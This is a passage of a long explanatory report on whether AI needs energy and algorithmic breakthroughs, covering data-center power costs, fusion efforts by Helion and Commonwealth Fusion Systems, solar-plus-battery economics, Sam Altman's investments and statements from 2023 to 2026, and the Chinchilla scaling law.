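Taken literally, "no way to get there" is false for any level of demand that forecasters expect by 2030. It's doubtful even for the extreme case of 8,600 TWh in 2035. Ten years of solar construction at the 2024 rate would by itself add about 6,000 TWh of annual generation, and manufacturers could raise that rate by building more factories, as they have for decades. This would not require a discovery, though it would take a vast amount of land, storage and money.

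High electricity prices are a fairly weak obstacle to AI's growth because they add little to the cost of a data center. The IEA estimates that electricity from onsite gas plants in the United States costs $180–220 per megawatt-hour if the turbines are only moderately reliable, while large industrial users pay as little as $60 for grid power in Texas and Louisiana. But a data center costs $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, five to ten times as much as a nuclear plant. One kilowatt running nonstop uses 8.76 megawatt-hours a year, so paying $200 instead of $60 adds about $1,200 a year, or around 3% of what the company spent on the building and its chips. Leaving the chips idle would cost far more. Higher electricity prices matter more to smaller AI firms, and to households and other businesses that share a grid with AI companies.

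Altman's argument is stronger on timing. Power shortages are delaying data centers, and better technology could shorten the delays. But he named fusion, which had never supplied power commercially, and a new kind of plant is unlikely to fix the current shortage. Faster permits, more transformer factories and data centers that agree to use less power at peak times would all help sooner.

Altman said at Davos that none of the technologies AI would bring investment to were "burning carbon". That forecast was half right. AI companies have put money into solar and wind farms, nuclear power and geothermal energy, but they have also set off a boom in gas. In April 2025 the IEA expected data centers' emissions to rise from 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to 300 million in 2035, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). A year later the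 IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* put the 2035 figure at about 350 million. The November 2026 outlook, as 金融界 reports it, projects that emissions will grow by 70% by 2030, mainly from gas and coal plants. Starting from 180 million tonnes, that would be about 306 million in 2030, slightly more than the IEA had first forecast for 2035.

The same outlook projects that governments in Southeast Asia will rely on coal for longer than previously forecast, as air conditioning and data centers push up demand. According to *Is the Energy Crisis Accelerating the Clean Energy Transition?* (Boshell, 2026), concern about energy security is also prolonging coal use in some countries. The war in the Middle East has disrupted gas supplies, so AI is not the only cause.

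None of this shows that AI's growth requires burning more carbon. According to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report*, renewable output is expected to grow by about 1,000 TWh a year, more than ten times the growth in data centers' use. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that world emissions may even have peaked in 2025. But a solar farm that supplies a new data center can't also replace an old coal plant, so even if world emissions fall, they may fall more slowly than they would have without AI.

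A company that wants clean power around the clock will find the last few hours hardest to cover. The IEA calculates that wind, solar power and batteries can match up to 80% of a data center's use hour by hour, at roughly the cost of the usual practice of matching total use over a year. Covering nearly all of it costs more, mainly because long dark or windless spells require more storage. Nuclear, geothermal and hydroelectric plants can fill the gap where they exist, but they are slow to build or tied to particular places. Cheap fusion power, or cheap storage for several days' supply, would be most valuable here. Without either, a company that needs power quickly will usually burn gas.

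## Fusion and cheaper solar power: how close the named breakthroughs are

At Davos, Altman named fusion and radically cheaper solar power with storage as possible energy breakthroughs. Nobody has yet built a fusion machine that produces more electricity than it uses. Solar power with batteries already works, and in the sunniest places it may now be cheap enough to run a data center for most of the year.

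### Three fusion milestones

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as happens in the sun. Existing nuclear power plants use fission, which splits heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at very high speed. On Earth, this requires heating the fuel to more than 100 million degrees Celsius. The fuel is then a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from their nuclei, and a fusion machine has to keep it hot and dense long enough for many nuclei to fuse.

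The easiest fuel to use is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Deuterium comes from water, but tritium barely exists in nature and half of it decays every 12 years, so a power plant would have to make its own. The reaction also releases fast neutrons that damage the machine.

People often use "net energy" for very different achievements:

- **Fuel gain.** Fusion releases more energy than the machine delivered to the fuel. Physicists call the ratio Q, so this means a Q above 1.
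- **Net electricity.** The whole machine generates more electricity than it consumes, including what its lasers, magnets and pumps use.
- **Commercial power.** A plant runs reliably and sells electricity at a price that competes with other sources.

The National Ignition Facility, a US government laboratory in California, reached the first milestone in December 2022. Its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules (MJ) to a fuel capsule and fusion released 3.15 MJ, a Q of about 1.5. In April 2025 the laboratory got 8.6 MJ from a similar laser pulse, a Q of just over 4. But the lasers draw roughly 300 MJ from the grid for each shot, so even the 2025 shot released only about 3% as much energy as the electricity it used, and that energy was heat and radiation. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) reports that no other machine has yet passed a Q of 1. Nobody has reached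 the second or third milestone.

The Q that a power plant needs depends on how much energy it wastes. Suppose a plant uses 20 MJ of electricity to put 10 MJ of heat into its plasma, and its steam turbine converts 40% of the resulting heat into electricity. At a Q of 1, fusion adds another 10 MJ of heat. The turbine converts the combined 20 MJ of heat into 8 MJ of electricity, 12 MJ less than the plant used. The plant breaks even at a Q of 4, and it needs a considerably higher Q to run its other equipment and have electricity left to sell.

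### How Helion's machine is meant to work

Helion Energy, the company near Seattle in which Altman invested, hopes to manage with much less fusion by recovering most of the electricity it puts in. It is testing its seventh prototype, a 19-meter machine called Polaris. Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* and Helion's *Converting fusion energy into electricity* describe a process that works in pulses:

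1. Capacitors, which store electric charge and can release it almost instantly, send about 50 MJ into the machine's magnets.
2. Magnetic pulses form a ring of plasma at each end of the machine. Each ring resembles a spinning smoke ring and largely holds itself together.
3. The magnets fire the rings at each other at up to 1.6 million kilometers per hour. They collide in the middle and merge, which heats them.
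4. Stronger magnets squeeze the merged plasma until its nuclei fuse.
5. The plasma expands and pushes back against the magnetic field. The changing field drives a current through the surrounding coils, and this current recharges the capacitors.

The fusion takes a fraction of a millisecond, and the machine uses no steam turbine. In GeekWire's *Helion gives behind the scenes tour of secretive 60 foot fusion prototype*, Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, compares the last step to regenerative braking, which returns some of an electric car's energy to its battery when the driver slows down. Helion's machine has to return a little more energy than it started with.

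The amount of energy fusion must supply depends heavily on the efficiency of that step. If the machine recovers 95% of all the energy in the plasma, as Helion has claimed is possible, fusion has to supply only about 2.6 MJ in a 50 MJ pulse for the capacitors to fully recharge. If it recovers 85%, fusion has to supply nearly 9 MJ. In either case, the required Q would be far lower than for a steam plant. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told *Scientific American* that this would be a real advantage if Helion can do it.

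The calculation assumes that the energy from fusion stays in the plasma, where the coils can capture it. When deuterium fuses with tritium, neutrons carry away about 80% of the energy. Helion wants its commercial plants to run on deuterium and helium-3, a light form of helium, because this mix loses much less energy to neutrons. But the mix must be heated to about 200 million degrees, and helium-3 is so scarce that Helion plans to make its own.

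### Helion's results and its contract with Microsoft

Early in 2026, Helion announced that its Polaris prototype had reached 150 million degrees, up from 100 million in the previous prototype, and had fused deuterium and tritium. Both are advances, but a high temperature doesn't show how much energy the machine produced or recovered. Helion has published no result showing net electricity.

Helion has also lowered its goal for Polaris, which it once expected to demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. It now aims to "demonstrate electricity from fusion", which means showing that some of the energy returned to the capacitors came from fusion. A machine that loses far more electricity than it gains could pass that test. Helion says the word "net" was unclear and did not fit the prototype's commercial purpose. But net electricity is a common goal in the industry, as Neuhauser notes in *Helion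 quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (2026), and would matter most to a customer.

Some physicists doubt that the design can work. John Slough, a Helion co-founder whose research led to the machine, told *Scientific American* that colliding the plasma rings so fast makes them unstable, and that they would lose their magnetic field before enough fusion took place. Karl Lackner, of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, and his colleagues question Helion's assumption that the nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them. Hot electrons radiate energy away, so the machine would need more fusion to make up the loss. The French physicist Timothée Nicolas told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he described himself as a pessimist about fusion companies in general.

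Kirtley says that Slough relies on outdated models and that the pulses end before most instabilities can grow. Helion answers Lackner similarly, arguing that the electrons don't have time to catch up. Measurements from Polaris could settle much of this, but the company publishes very little peer-reviewed data on how its plasma performs, so outsiders can't tell whether it has solved these problems or is still working on them.

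Helion is building its first power plant, Orion, in Malaga, Washington. In 2023 it agreed to open the plant by 2028 and supply Microsoft with 50 megawatts by 2029, with financial penalties if it failed to deliver. In December 2025, Helion still predicted on its website that the plant would produce electricity by 2028. Its *The world's first fusion power plant* now mentions only "initial operations" in 2028, without defining the term.

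Jackie Siebens, Helion's director of public affairs, told a conference in the summer of 2026 that "in no universe" would Orion reach its full 50 MW in 2028. She said the contract requires the plant to be connected to the grid and begin operations by the end of that year. Helion may therefore still meet the contract's deadline without reaching full power. Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026), published in late November, puts the new target for full power at the end of 2030.

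Even the new date leaves about four years to get from an unproven prototype to a working plant. Nuclear Engineering International's *Helion advances fusion energy program* calls grid electricity by 2028 "highly improbable". Investors are more confident. Helion (2026) announced in June that it had raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, nearly three times its value in January 2025. By September the round had grown to $500 million (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*).

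### Commonwealth Fusion Systems

Helion's best-funded rival, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, is building a more familiar machine, a tokamak, which is a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold the plasma in place. Physicists have worked with tokamaks for decades. The main novelty is the magnets, which use high-temperature superconductors to produce a much stronger field than older magnets, so the company can build a smaller machine.

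Its demonstration machine, SPARC, is under construction in Massachusetts. In August 2026 the chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, described it as "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). The company expects SPARC to produce 50–100 MW of fusion power with a Q above 10. No magnetic machine has yet reached a Q of 1. The Joint European Torus in Britain came closest, with about 0.67 in 1997.

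SPARC will not generate electricity. A later plant in Virginia, ARC, is meant to supply about 400 MW from the early 2030s, and Google has agreed to buy 200 MW of that. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) puts Commonwealth's total funding at $4 billion, compared with $1.5 billion for Helion.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems' plans are easier for outsiders to check than Helion's. In June, the company announced five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of ARC (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). Peer review can't show that a plant will be cheap or reliable, but if SPARC falls short when it starts up, physicists will be able to see by how much. SPARC has not yet produced plasma, but Shankland, who works for the company, expects it to start up in the "coming months".

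Carter thinks a pilot plant in the 2030s is feasible. But even if Orion and ARC both ran at full power all year, together they would supply about 450 MW, less than 0.5% of the power data centers are likely to use in 2030. Fusion could matter a lot to AI later if companies can build the plants quickly and cheaply.

### Solar power with batteries

Cheaper solar power, Altman's other candidate, needs no new physics. Solar panels are cheap, but a data center runs all night, so the price that matters is for solar power with enough batteries to keep the supply nearly constant.

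The energy think tank Ember estimated this price in *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here and it changes everything* (2025). At average world prices for 2024, panels and batteries in Las Vegas could cover 97% of a constant demand for $104 per megawatt-hour, down from $132 a year earlier. Most of the saving came from batteries. According to the research firm BloombergNEF, a complete large battery system cost about $165 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2024, 40% less than in 2023. By late 2025, Ember put the cost of a large project outside China and the United States at about $125 per kilowatt-hour.

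A data center in a similar desert that needs a steady 1 GW would use 24 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day. Each gigawatt of panels there produces about 5 GWh on an average day, so 5 GW would usually be enough. In December, though, each gigawatt might produce closer to 4 GWh, so it makes sense to install 6 GW. The site also needs about 17 GWh of batteries, allowing for losses, to cover the 15 or 16 hours a day when the sun is too low for the panels to meet demand.

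At $700 per kilowatt, close to the world average for large solar farms in 2024, the system would cost:

Panels: 6 million kilowatts × $700 = $4.2 billion
Batteries: 17 million kilowatt-hours × $125 ≈ $2.1 billion
Total: about $6.3 billion

Repaying this over 20 years at 7% interest takes about $600 million a year, and maintenance at 2% of the purchase price adds about $125 million. If the system covers 97% of demand, it delivers 8.5 million MWh a year:

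$725 million ÷ 8.5 million MWh ≈ $85 per MWh.

American developers pay more, partly because of tariffs and labor costs. With panels at $1,200 per kilowatt and batteries at $250 per kilowatt-hour, the same system would cost about $11.5 billion and produce electricity at about $154 per MWh. That electricity price is still lower than the IEA's estimate for onsite gas power in the United States, but more than twice the price of the cheapest grid power in Texas.

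The missing 3% is a serious problem for a data center. It adds up to about 11 days a year, mostly in cloudy spells, and the batteries would run out after 17 hours without sun. Doubling them would add nearly $30 per MWh and still not get the site through a long storm. Keeping generators or a grid connection for those days would be cheaper, as would pausing work that can wait, such as some training runs. The panels would also need around 120 square kilometers, about twice the area of Manhattan. That is feasible in Nevada, but not on the outskirts of London, where winter sunshine is also far too weak for a system of this size.

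Whether this is a breakthrough depends on how much cheaper "radically cheaper" has to be. At 2023 battery prices, the electricity in the example would have cost about $120 per MWh instead of $85, so cheaper batteries alone have cut the cost by nearly 30% in about two years. Battery prices fell without any announced discovery, as manufacturers made more batteries, competed harder and improved existing designs. Solar power with storage is still well on its way to being a breakthrough in sunny regions by the looser standard that suits energy, and it is much closer than fusion to what Altman asked for.

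### Altman's energy investments

Altman became Helion's chairman in 2015 and put in $375 million of the $500 million the company raised in 2021. In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against him and OpenAI, he confirmed in court that he owned about a third of Helion. GeekWire reports that court disclosures valued the stake at about $1.65 billion in late 2025. At the price investors paid in June 2026, a third of the company would be worth about $5 billion.

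He also has money in other energy companies. He chaired Oklo, which is developing small fission reactors, until April 2025, and he has invested in Exowatt, a startup that stores the sun's heat and turns it into electricity when customers need it. He spoke favorably of fusion, fission, and solar power with storage in his Davos interview, and he has backed a company in each field.

OpenAI may become a customer of Helion. Altman said in court that a 2024 agreement between the two companies gave OpenAI the opportunity to buy power later. In March 2026 he left Helion's board because the companies were exploring a larger partnership, and he said he would stay out of the negotiations but keep his financial interest (Lamba, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership*). Axios reported at the time that the talks involved 5 GW by 2030 and 50 GW by 2035.

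The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion* points out that 5 GW would take about 100 of Helion's 50 MW reactors. Helion now hopes to have its first reactor at full power by the end of 2030, so the 5 GW part of the plan looks out of reach. Altman testified in May that he knew of a second agreement, made in March 2026, but not its details. He also said that OpenAI had never bought or received power from Helion.

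He also testified that he had always recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion, by which he said he meant "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". He could still have influenced earlier stages, and he acknowledged that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and compute. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to him on May 8 as part of an investigation into potential conflicts of interest. Six Republican state attorneys general have asked the US securities regulator to examine allegations that he pressed OpenAI to invest in companies he partly owns, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*.

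Altman gains if investors and governments believe that AI can't grow without fusion, whether or not that's true, which is a good reason not to take his word for it. But his stake doesn't make the claim false, and he may well have invested in Helion because he already believed in fusion. He became its chairman seven years before ChatGPT came out, so he didn't take up fusion to solve a problem ChatGPT had created.

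The IEA, which has no stake in Helion, shares Altman's view that demand will grow quickly but doesn't expect fusion to meet any meaningful part of it by 2030. Helion's own schedule is now consistent with that.

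## What Altman has said about new ideas in AI, 2023 to 2026

Eleven weeks before the Davos interview, Altman told an audience in Cambridge, England, that "we need another breakthrough". He was talking about AI research that time, so the quotation would have suited TechRadar's headline much better than the Davos remark. He has returned to the subject many times since, usually with more confidence, and he doesn't always make clear whether he means AGI or superintelligence.

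### Cambridge, November 2023

Altman was in Cambridge on 1 November 2023 to accept the Hawking Fellowship Award on behalf of OpenAI's team. Someone asked him whether scaling LLMs further would lead to AGI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI* has the fullest version of his reply, which includes the sentence "I think we need another breakthrough." The Hermiston Herald left out "I think", which makes him sound more certain. He said OpenAI would keep pushing LLMs, and compared this to climbing a hill whose peak was "still pretty far away". But he doubted that pushing LLMs further would produce something he considered "critical to a general intelligence".

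He then moved from AGI to superintelligence ("Let's use the word superintelligence now") and said that a superintelligence must be able to discover new physics. He didn't think training a model to copy human behavior and text would be enough, and he called finding what was missing OpenAI's "next quest". His answer treats a new idea as necessary for both AGI and superintelligence.

This is the closest Altman has come to saying what the 2026 headline suggests, but it is weaker than "no way to get there". He limited the claim to what developers could do "within reason", and allowed that everything else might emerge if they pushed LLMs "super far". His claim was about time and cost, and he left open whether scaling alone could work in principle.

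Two well-known critics of LLMs took him to mean more than that. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had argued since 2022 that scaling would not lead to AGI, summed up the answer as "Deep learning is hitting a wall". Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, took it to mean that scaling LLMs was giving diminishing returns. Neither summary fits Altman's description of LLMs as a hill whose peak is still far away. Altman was complaining that a model trained only to imitate people won't discover what people don't know.

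Reasoning models partly address that complaint. In reinforcement learning, a model can earn a reward for a correct solution that no human has written down, so it isn't limited to imitation. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, by 龙, presents a July 2026 podcast interview with Altman in Chinese. In it, he recalled that GPT-4 had already convinced OpenAI it could find a way to make models reason. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so when he spoke in Cambridge he may have had a good idea of what the next breakthrough would be. But he was recalling this three years later, and at the time he described the question as open.

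### Growing confidence, 2024 and 2025

By September 2024, the month OpenAI released o1, Altman sounded much surer. In his essay "The Intelligence Age", he wrote that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days", or later, but that "I'm confident we'll get there". Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, points out how imprecise this timeframe is. Two thousand days from the essay would be early 2030, and 5,000 would be mid-2038. Altman was confident because, he said, deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) works and gets predictably better with scale. He expected researchers to solve the remaining problems and didn't single out any new idea as necessary.

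In January 2025 Altman went further on AGI, writing on his blog that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". This is his clearest statement that AGI needs no further breakthrough. He made no such claim about superintelligence. According to Time, he wrote only that OpenAI was "beginning to turn our aim" toward it. Two weeks later, rumors spread that the company had secretly made the breakthrough to superintelligence, and Fortune (2025) reported that Altman was trying to lower expectations.

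In *The Gentle Singularity*, his June 2025 essay on superintelligence, Altman wrote that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us" and that the insights behind GPT-4 and o3, a later reasoning model, "will take us very far". He didn't say they would take us all the way to superintelligence. He expected AI to help researchers discover "better algorithms", among other things, and called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", meaning an early form of AI doing the research that produces better AI. In this account, new ideas would make progress faster. He also wrote that "we do need to solve the safety issues", but that is a separate problem from making AI more capable.

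Two months later he spoke as though some ideas were still missing. *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) describes Altman's CNBC interview of 8 August 2025, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5. The presenter, Andrew Sorkin, asked how many researchers the companies were fighting over and what these people knew that others didn't. Altman replied that the bet was that these researchers could discover "the remaining ideas to get to superintelligence", and that these would be "a handful of algorithmic ideas".

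After Cambridge, this is his most direct suggestion that superintelligence needs new ideas, since "remaining ideas to get to it" are presumably ideas it can't do without. But he was explaining why companies paid so much for a few people, with one offer reportedly above $1 billion, and he called the reasoning a "bet" and a "hope". He also thought the companies were looking too narrowly, and estimated that tens or even hundreds of thousands of people in the world were capable of this kind of work.

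GPT-5 disappointed many people who had expected a large advance, and later that August Fortune (2025) described Altman as retreating from the language of AGI. By December he was using the word "breakthrough" again, but for something rather different. The Independent's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman predicts next big AI breakthrough* (2025) reports his view that the next one toward superhuman AI would be "infinite, perfect memory", with a system recalling every detail of its user's life. He said OpenAI was working to get there in 2026. Such a memory could use a new principle or just be a very large store of notes that the model searches, depending on how a company builds it. Altman was describing what he wanted the system to do, so his prediction is little evidence of whether building it would take a new idea.

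### The "new architecture" and Marcus's claim

Altman made two easily confused remarks in February 2026, the first of them about AGI. He told *Forbes*, for a profile that appeared on 3 February, "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it." Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors, told *Forbes* that he didn't think AGI was anywhere close. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Expects to Get What He Wants* notes that Altman soon explained he had meant his remark as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* quotes the rest of his correction. He said that AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" and added, "I don't think we need a big one."

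Eleven days later he spoke at the opening of TreeHacks, a student programming event at Stanford University. "I bet there is another new architecture to find," he said, one that would be as big an advance as transformers were over LSTMs. An architecture is a network's basic design, and the LSTM (long short-term memory network) is one of the word-by-word designs that transformers replaced. A gain of that size would easily count as an algorithmic breakthrough.

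In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, published in March, Marcus presented the Stanford remark as an admission that AGI can't be reached without such a discovery. He called it "a significant retrenchment" from the January 2025 blog post and a sign that insiders were losing faith in pure scaling.

Altman said that a better architecture exists and advised students to look for it with AI's help. He expected someone to find it, but he didn't say that AGI depends on it or that current architectures can't get there. He seems to have been answering a question about which neglected area of AI might suddenly take off, as OpenAI's own work once did.

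The rest of the talk makes Marcus's reading even less likely. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports that Altman expected AGI to exist by the time the second-year students in his audience graduated, in about 2028. That leaves very little time to discover a new architecture, test it and train a leading model with it. He also said that GPT-2 had made it clear to him in 2019 that the idea behind scaling was fundamentally right.

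Marcus's best argument is the comparison with the transformer. Today's LLMs would hardly have been affordable without it, so another gain of that size might also be necessary in practice. Altman may believe that, but he didn't say so. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, takes the same remark to mean only that the transformer isn't the final form of AI, which is much closer to what Altman said.

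The *Forbes* interview would have supported Marcus's case better. In it, Altman accepted that AGI required more breakthroughs, not just more compute and data. But he also said he didn't think it needed a big one, so even that interview contradicts the word "major" in Marcus's headline. If Altman ever fully conceded the point, he did so in Cambridge in 2023, when Marcus was already citing him in support.

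Altman still sounded confident in scaling when he returned to Stanford in June 2026. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* quotes him as saying that betting against the scaling of LLMs "feels quite misguided to me". He pointed to an OpenAI model that had recently disproved a mathematical conjecture, and concluded that LLMs can find new knowledge. This answers much of his own objection from Cambridge, although physics, unlike mathematics, usually needs a laboratory. He also admitted that on very long tasks requiring good judgment, LLMs "seem much worse than people".

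### July and August 2026

In the weeks around TechRadar's article, Altman was talking about how far AI had already come. His statement that "We're now, like, in the singularity" came out on 25 July. According to ABC News, he said he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment "at the lunch table in a very not-serious way". He used "singularity" to mean self-improvement that could begin before AGI and eventually lead to superintelligence, and he didn't call for any new idea.

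Three days later, in the interview that 龙 presents, he said that AGI was very close but not quite here. He found it hard to name things that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 couldn't do, but he said it couldn't keep learning in real time or carry out complex physical tasks on its own. He expected robots to have their equivalent of ChatGPT's launch within two to three years. He didn't say whether continual learning would take a new idea or further work on existing ones.

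Altman uses "singularity" more loosely than many people, who mean something that happens after AGI. In *The Gentle Singularity* he had described it as a gradual process that "happens bit by bit". On that definition, it could begin with AI tools that speed up research, so he could announce it while still waiting for AGI.

He was more cautious with the podcaster David Senra on 23 August, three days after TechRadar's article. He said that when GPT-4 came out, he had expected it to upend the software industry quickly, but that the economy and people's habits change more slowly than he had thought. As an example, he said he still clicked through emails and copied text between apps, as he had for 20 years, even though he had Codex, OpenAI's tool for handing computer work to an AI agent.

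This was the closest Altman came to a "reality check" that month, and it was about how fast people adopt AI. In 虎嗅网's Chinese version of the interview, he says that the newest models are already quite smart and that he feels more held back by how little they know about him and his work. That remark is about today's products, and he did not suggest that AGI or superintelligence needed a new idea.

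Senra also asked whether a lone researcher outside the big labs might find a breakthrough. Altman said it was certainly possible, though he couldn't put a probability on it. He compared research to startup investing, where the best bet can be worth more than all the others combined, and said he wanted OpenAI to attract people with strong beliefs in unproven ideas.

### The a16z interview of December 2026

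Altman's latest long interview came out on 6 December 2026 on a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. He told Ben Horowitz, one of the firm's founders, and Erik Torenberg that people in San Francisco were right to think "we are on the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his prediction that the next generation of models, given enough compute and some source of feedback, could invent things that were "just impossible to invent or discover before". His examples ranged from new chips to space elevators.

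He again named no idea that AI lacked. He worried mainly about what would happen if AI research became fully automatic. He was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and he wanted AI companies to accept "common limits about how fast and how far" it goes. He also wanted to keep AI from getting so far ahead of people that they could no longer understand it or make good predictions about the future. Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that he said this was a hard conclusion for a "natural-born tech accelerationist". He added that the limit need not last forever, because people will get smarter too.

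These limits concern AI far beyond human ability, so they are more relevant to superintelligence than to AGI. They would be a strange priority for someone who thought progress was stuck until researchers found a missing idea. But they don't prove that Altman is right about how close superintelligence is, and a company that sells AI can benefit when people believe its next product will be extraordinarily powerful.

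The interview also shows that it is hard to separate a new idea from scaling. Altman talked about "swarms" in which about 10,000 AI agents work on one problem without a leader and abandon an approach as soon as one of them finds a better one. In 茄子's Chinese version, he calls this an additional dimension of scaling. He had also discussed swarms in October on the Cheeky Pint episode *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, whose notes credit them to test-time compute (also called inference compute), which is the compute a trained model uses on a problem. Someone else could reasonably call a method for coordinating 10,000 agents a new idea, so Altman can say that scaling is working while his own researchers keep inventing new ways to scale.

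### Has his position changed?

The statements look less contradictory once they are sorted by subject:

| Date | Subject | View of new ideas in AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AGI and superintelligence | Necessary, at least "within reason" |
| September 2024 | Superintelligence | Confident; no particular idea named as necessary |
| January 2025 | AGI | Not necessary, since OpenAI knows how to build it |
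| June 2025 | Superintelligence | Valuable; the least likely work is done |
| August 2025 | Superintelligence | A handful apparently still necessary |
| 3 February 2026 | AGI | Many medium-sized ones necessary, but no big one |
| 14 February 2026 | AI research in general | A big one probably exists and would be valuable |
| July 2026 | AGI and the singularity | Some abilities missing; no new idea named |
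| August 2026 | Adoption of AI | Worth betting on; not described as necessary |
| December 2026 | The singularity and AI beyond human ability | None named as necessary |

In 2023, Altman thought that imitating human text was not enough. OpenAI then found a way to train models to reason, and by 2025 he had become more confident, which was a reasonable response to that result. In an earlier a16z interview, which StationLM transcribes, he said that after the discovery of scaling laws (the regular way that models improve with scale) he used to think "we're probably never going to get that lucky again".

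His statements about AGI from January 2025 and February 2026 are harder to reconcile. If OpenAI knew how to build AGI, it is strange that AGI still required many breakthroughs a year later. He may have meant that he knew the general route and expected to solve problems along the way, but most people would call that a promising plan rather than knowing how to build AGI. Or his standard for AGI may have risen, in which case both statements could be true, but they would use the word "AGI" in different senses. In July 2026 he acknowledged that people keep moving the goalposts, and said that in 2019 he and his colleagues would have called today's models AGI.

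His views on superintelligence have changed less. Since 2024 he has expected to reach it, assumed that researchers would find more ideas on the way, and increasingly expected AI to help find them. The "remaining ideas" of August 2025 fit this view if they are the sort that thousands of people could find. The new architecture he was inviting students to discover fits it too.

Altman's wording is a poor guide to small changes in his view. In June 2025 he wrote that "we are past the event horizon", the point of no return around a black hole. In July 2026 he said that we were in the singularity, and in December that we were on the eve of it. Taken literally, the last two statements are in the wrong order. It makes more sense to read all three as saying that change will come soon, and faster than people expect, than to conclude that he lost confidence between July and December.

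OpenAI's spending also doesn't settle whether Altman thinks the transformer is enough or expects something better to replace it. Its enormous orders for compute show that he expects to put the chips to good use, but a new architecture would probably run on many of the same chips, so he could place those orders either way.

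## The case that present methods are enough

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks researchers have already settled how far text models can go. "It is going to go to AGI," he says in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, where he also claims that OpenAI has "line of sight" to that goal. To extend this confidence to superintelligence, one needs four premises:

1. Scaling lowers a model's prediction error, and does so predictably.
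2. Lower prediction error brings new abilities.
3. Reinforcement learning and inference compute turn those abilities into useful work.
4. Developers can keep increasing compute and data.

If all of these hold for long enough, present methods will reach superintelligence without an algorithmic breakthrough. "Present methods" means what the leading AI companies do as of December 2026, including the small improvements they keep making. Reasoning models count too, whether or not they were a breakthrough in 2024, because they already exist.

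### Scaling laws

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a formula to the results, which researchers call the Chinchilla scaling law after the model that DeepMind built using it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, or average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A/N^α is the error from the model being too small, and B/D^β is the error from training it on too little text. E is the error that remains however large N and D become, because text is never fully predictable. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

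Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives it a loss of

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Now suppose a developer makes both numbers ten times larger. This takes about 100 times the compute, because the amount of calculation depends on the two multiplied together. The loss becomes

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81.

A hundredfold increase in compute has lowered the loss by only about 6%. Another hundredfold increase would lower it to 1.75, a gain about half as large. These are the diminishing returns that critics of scaling have in mind.

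Supporters can reply that no model could remove E, so the fair comparison is between the avoidable errors, which halve each time, from about 0.25 to 0.12 to 0.06. The remaining error isn't obviously a limit on intelligence either, because some of it comes from writers' free choice of words, which even a superintelligence couldn't always guess.

The exact numbers are uncertain. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the published values fit DeepMind's data poorly. Under their corrected fit, E is about 1.82 and the loss in the example falls from 1.97 to 1.89. The two estimates of E differ by about as much as loss falls under the original fit when compute increases a hundredfold. Both fits still support the first premise, that loss falls smoothly as models and data grow, at a rate developers can estimate in advance from smaller models.

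### OpenAI's loss figures

AI companies used to keep the losses of their best models secret. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), made the first large release in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post of 22 November. He argues that the many techniques behind modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. Prediction and compression are equivalent because predictable text takes less space to store. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, an ideal code needs one bit to record it, compared with three bits if the probability is one eighth.

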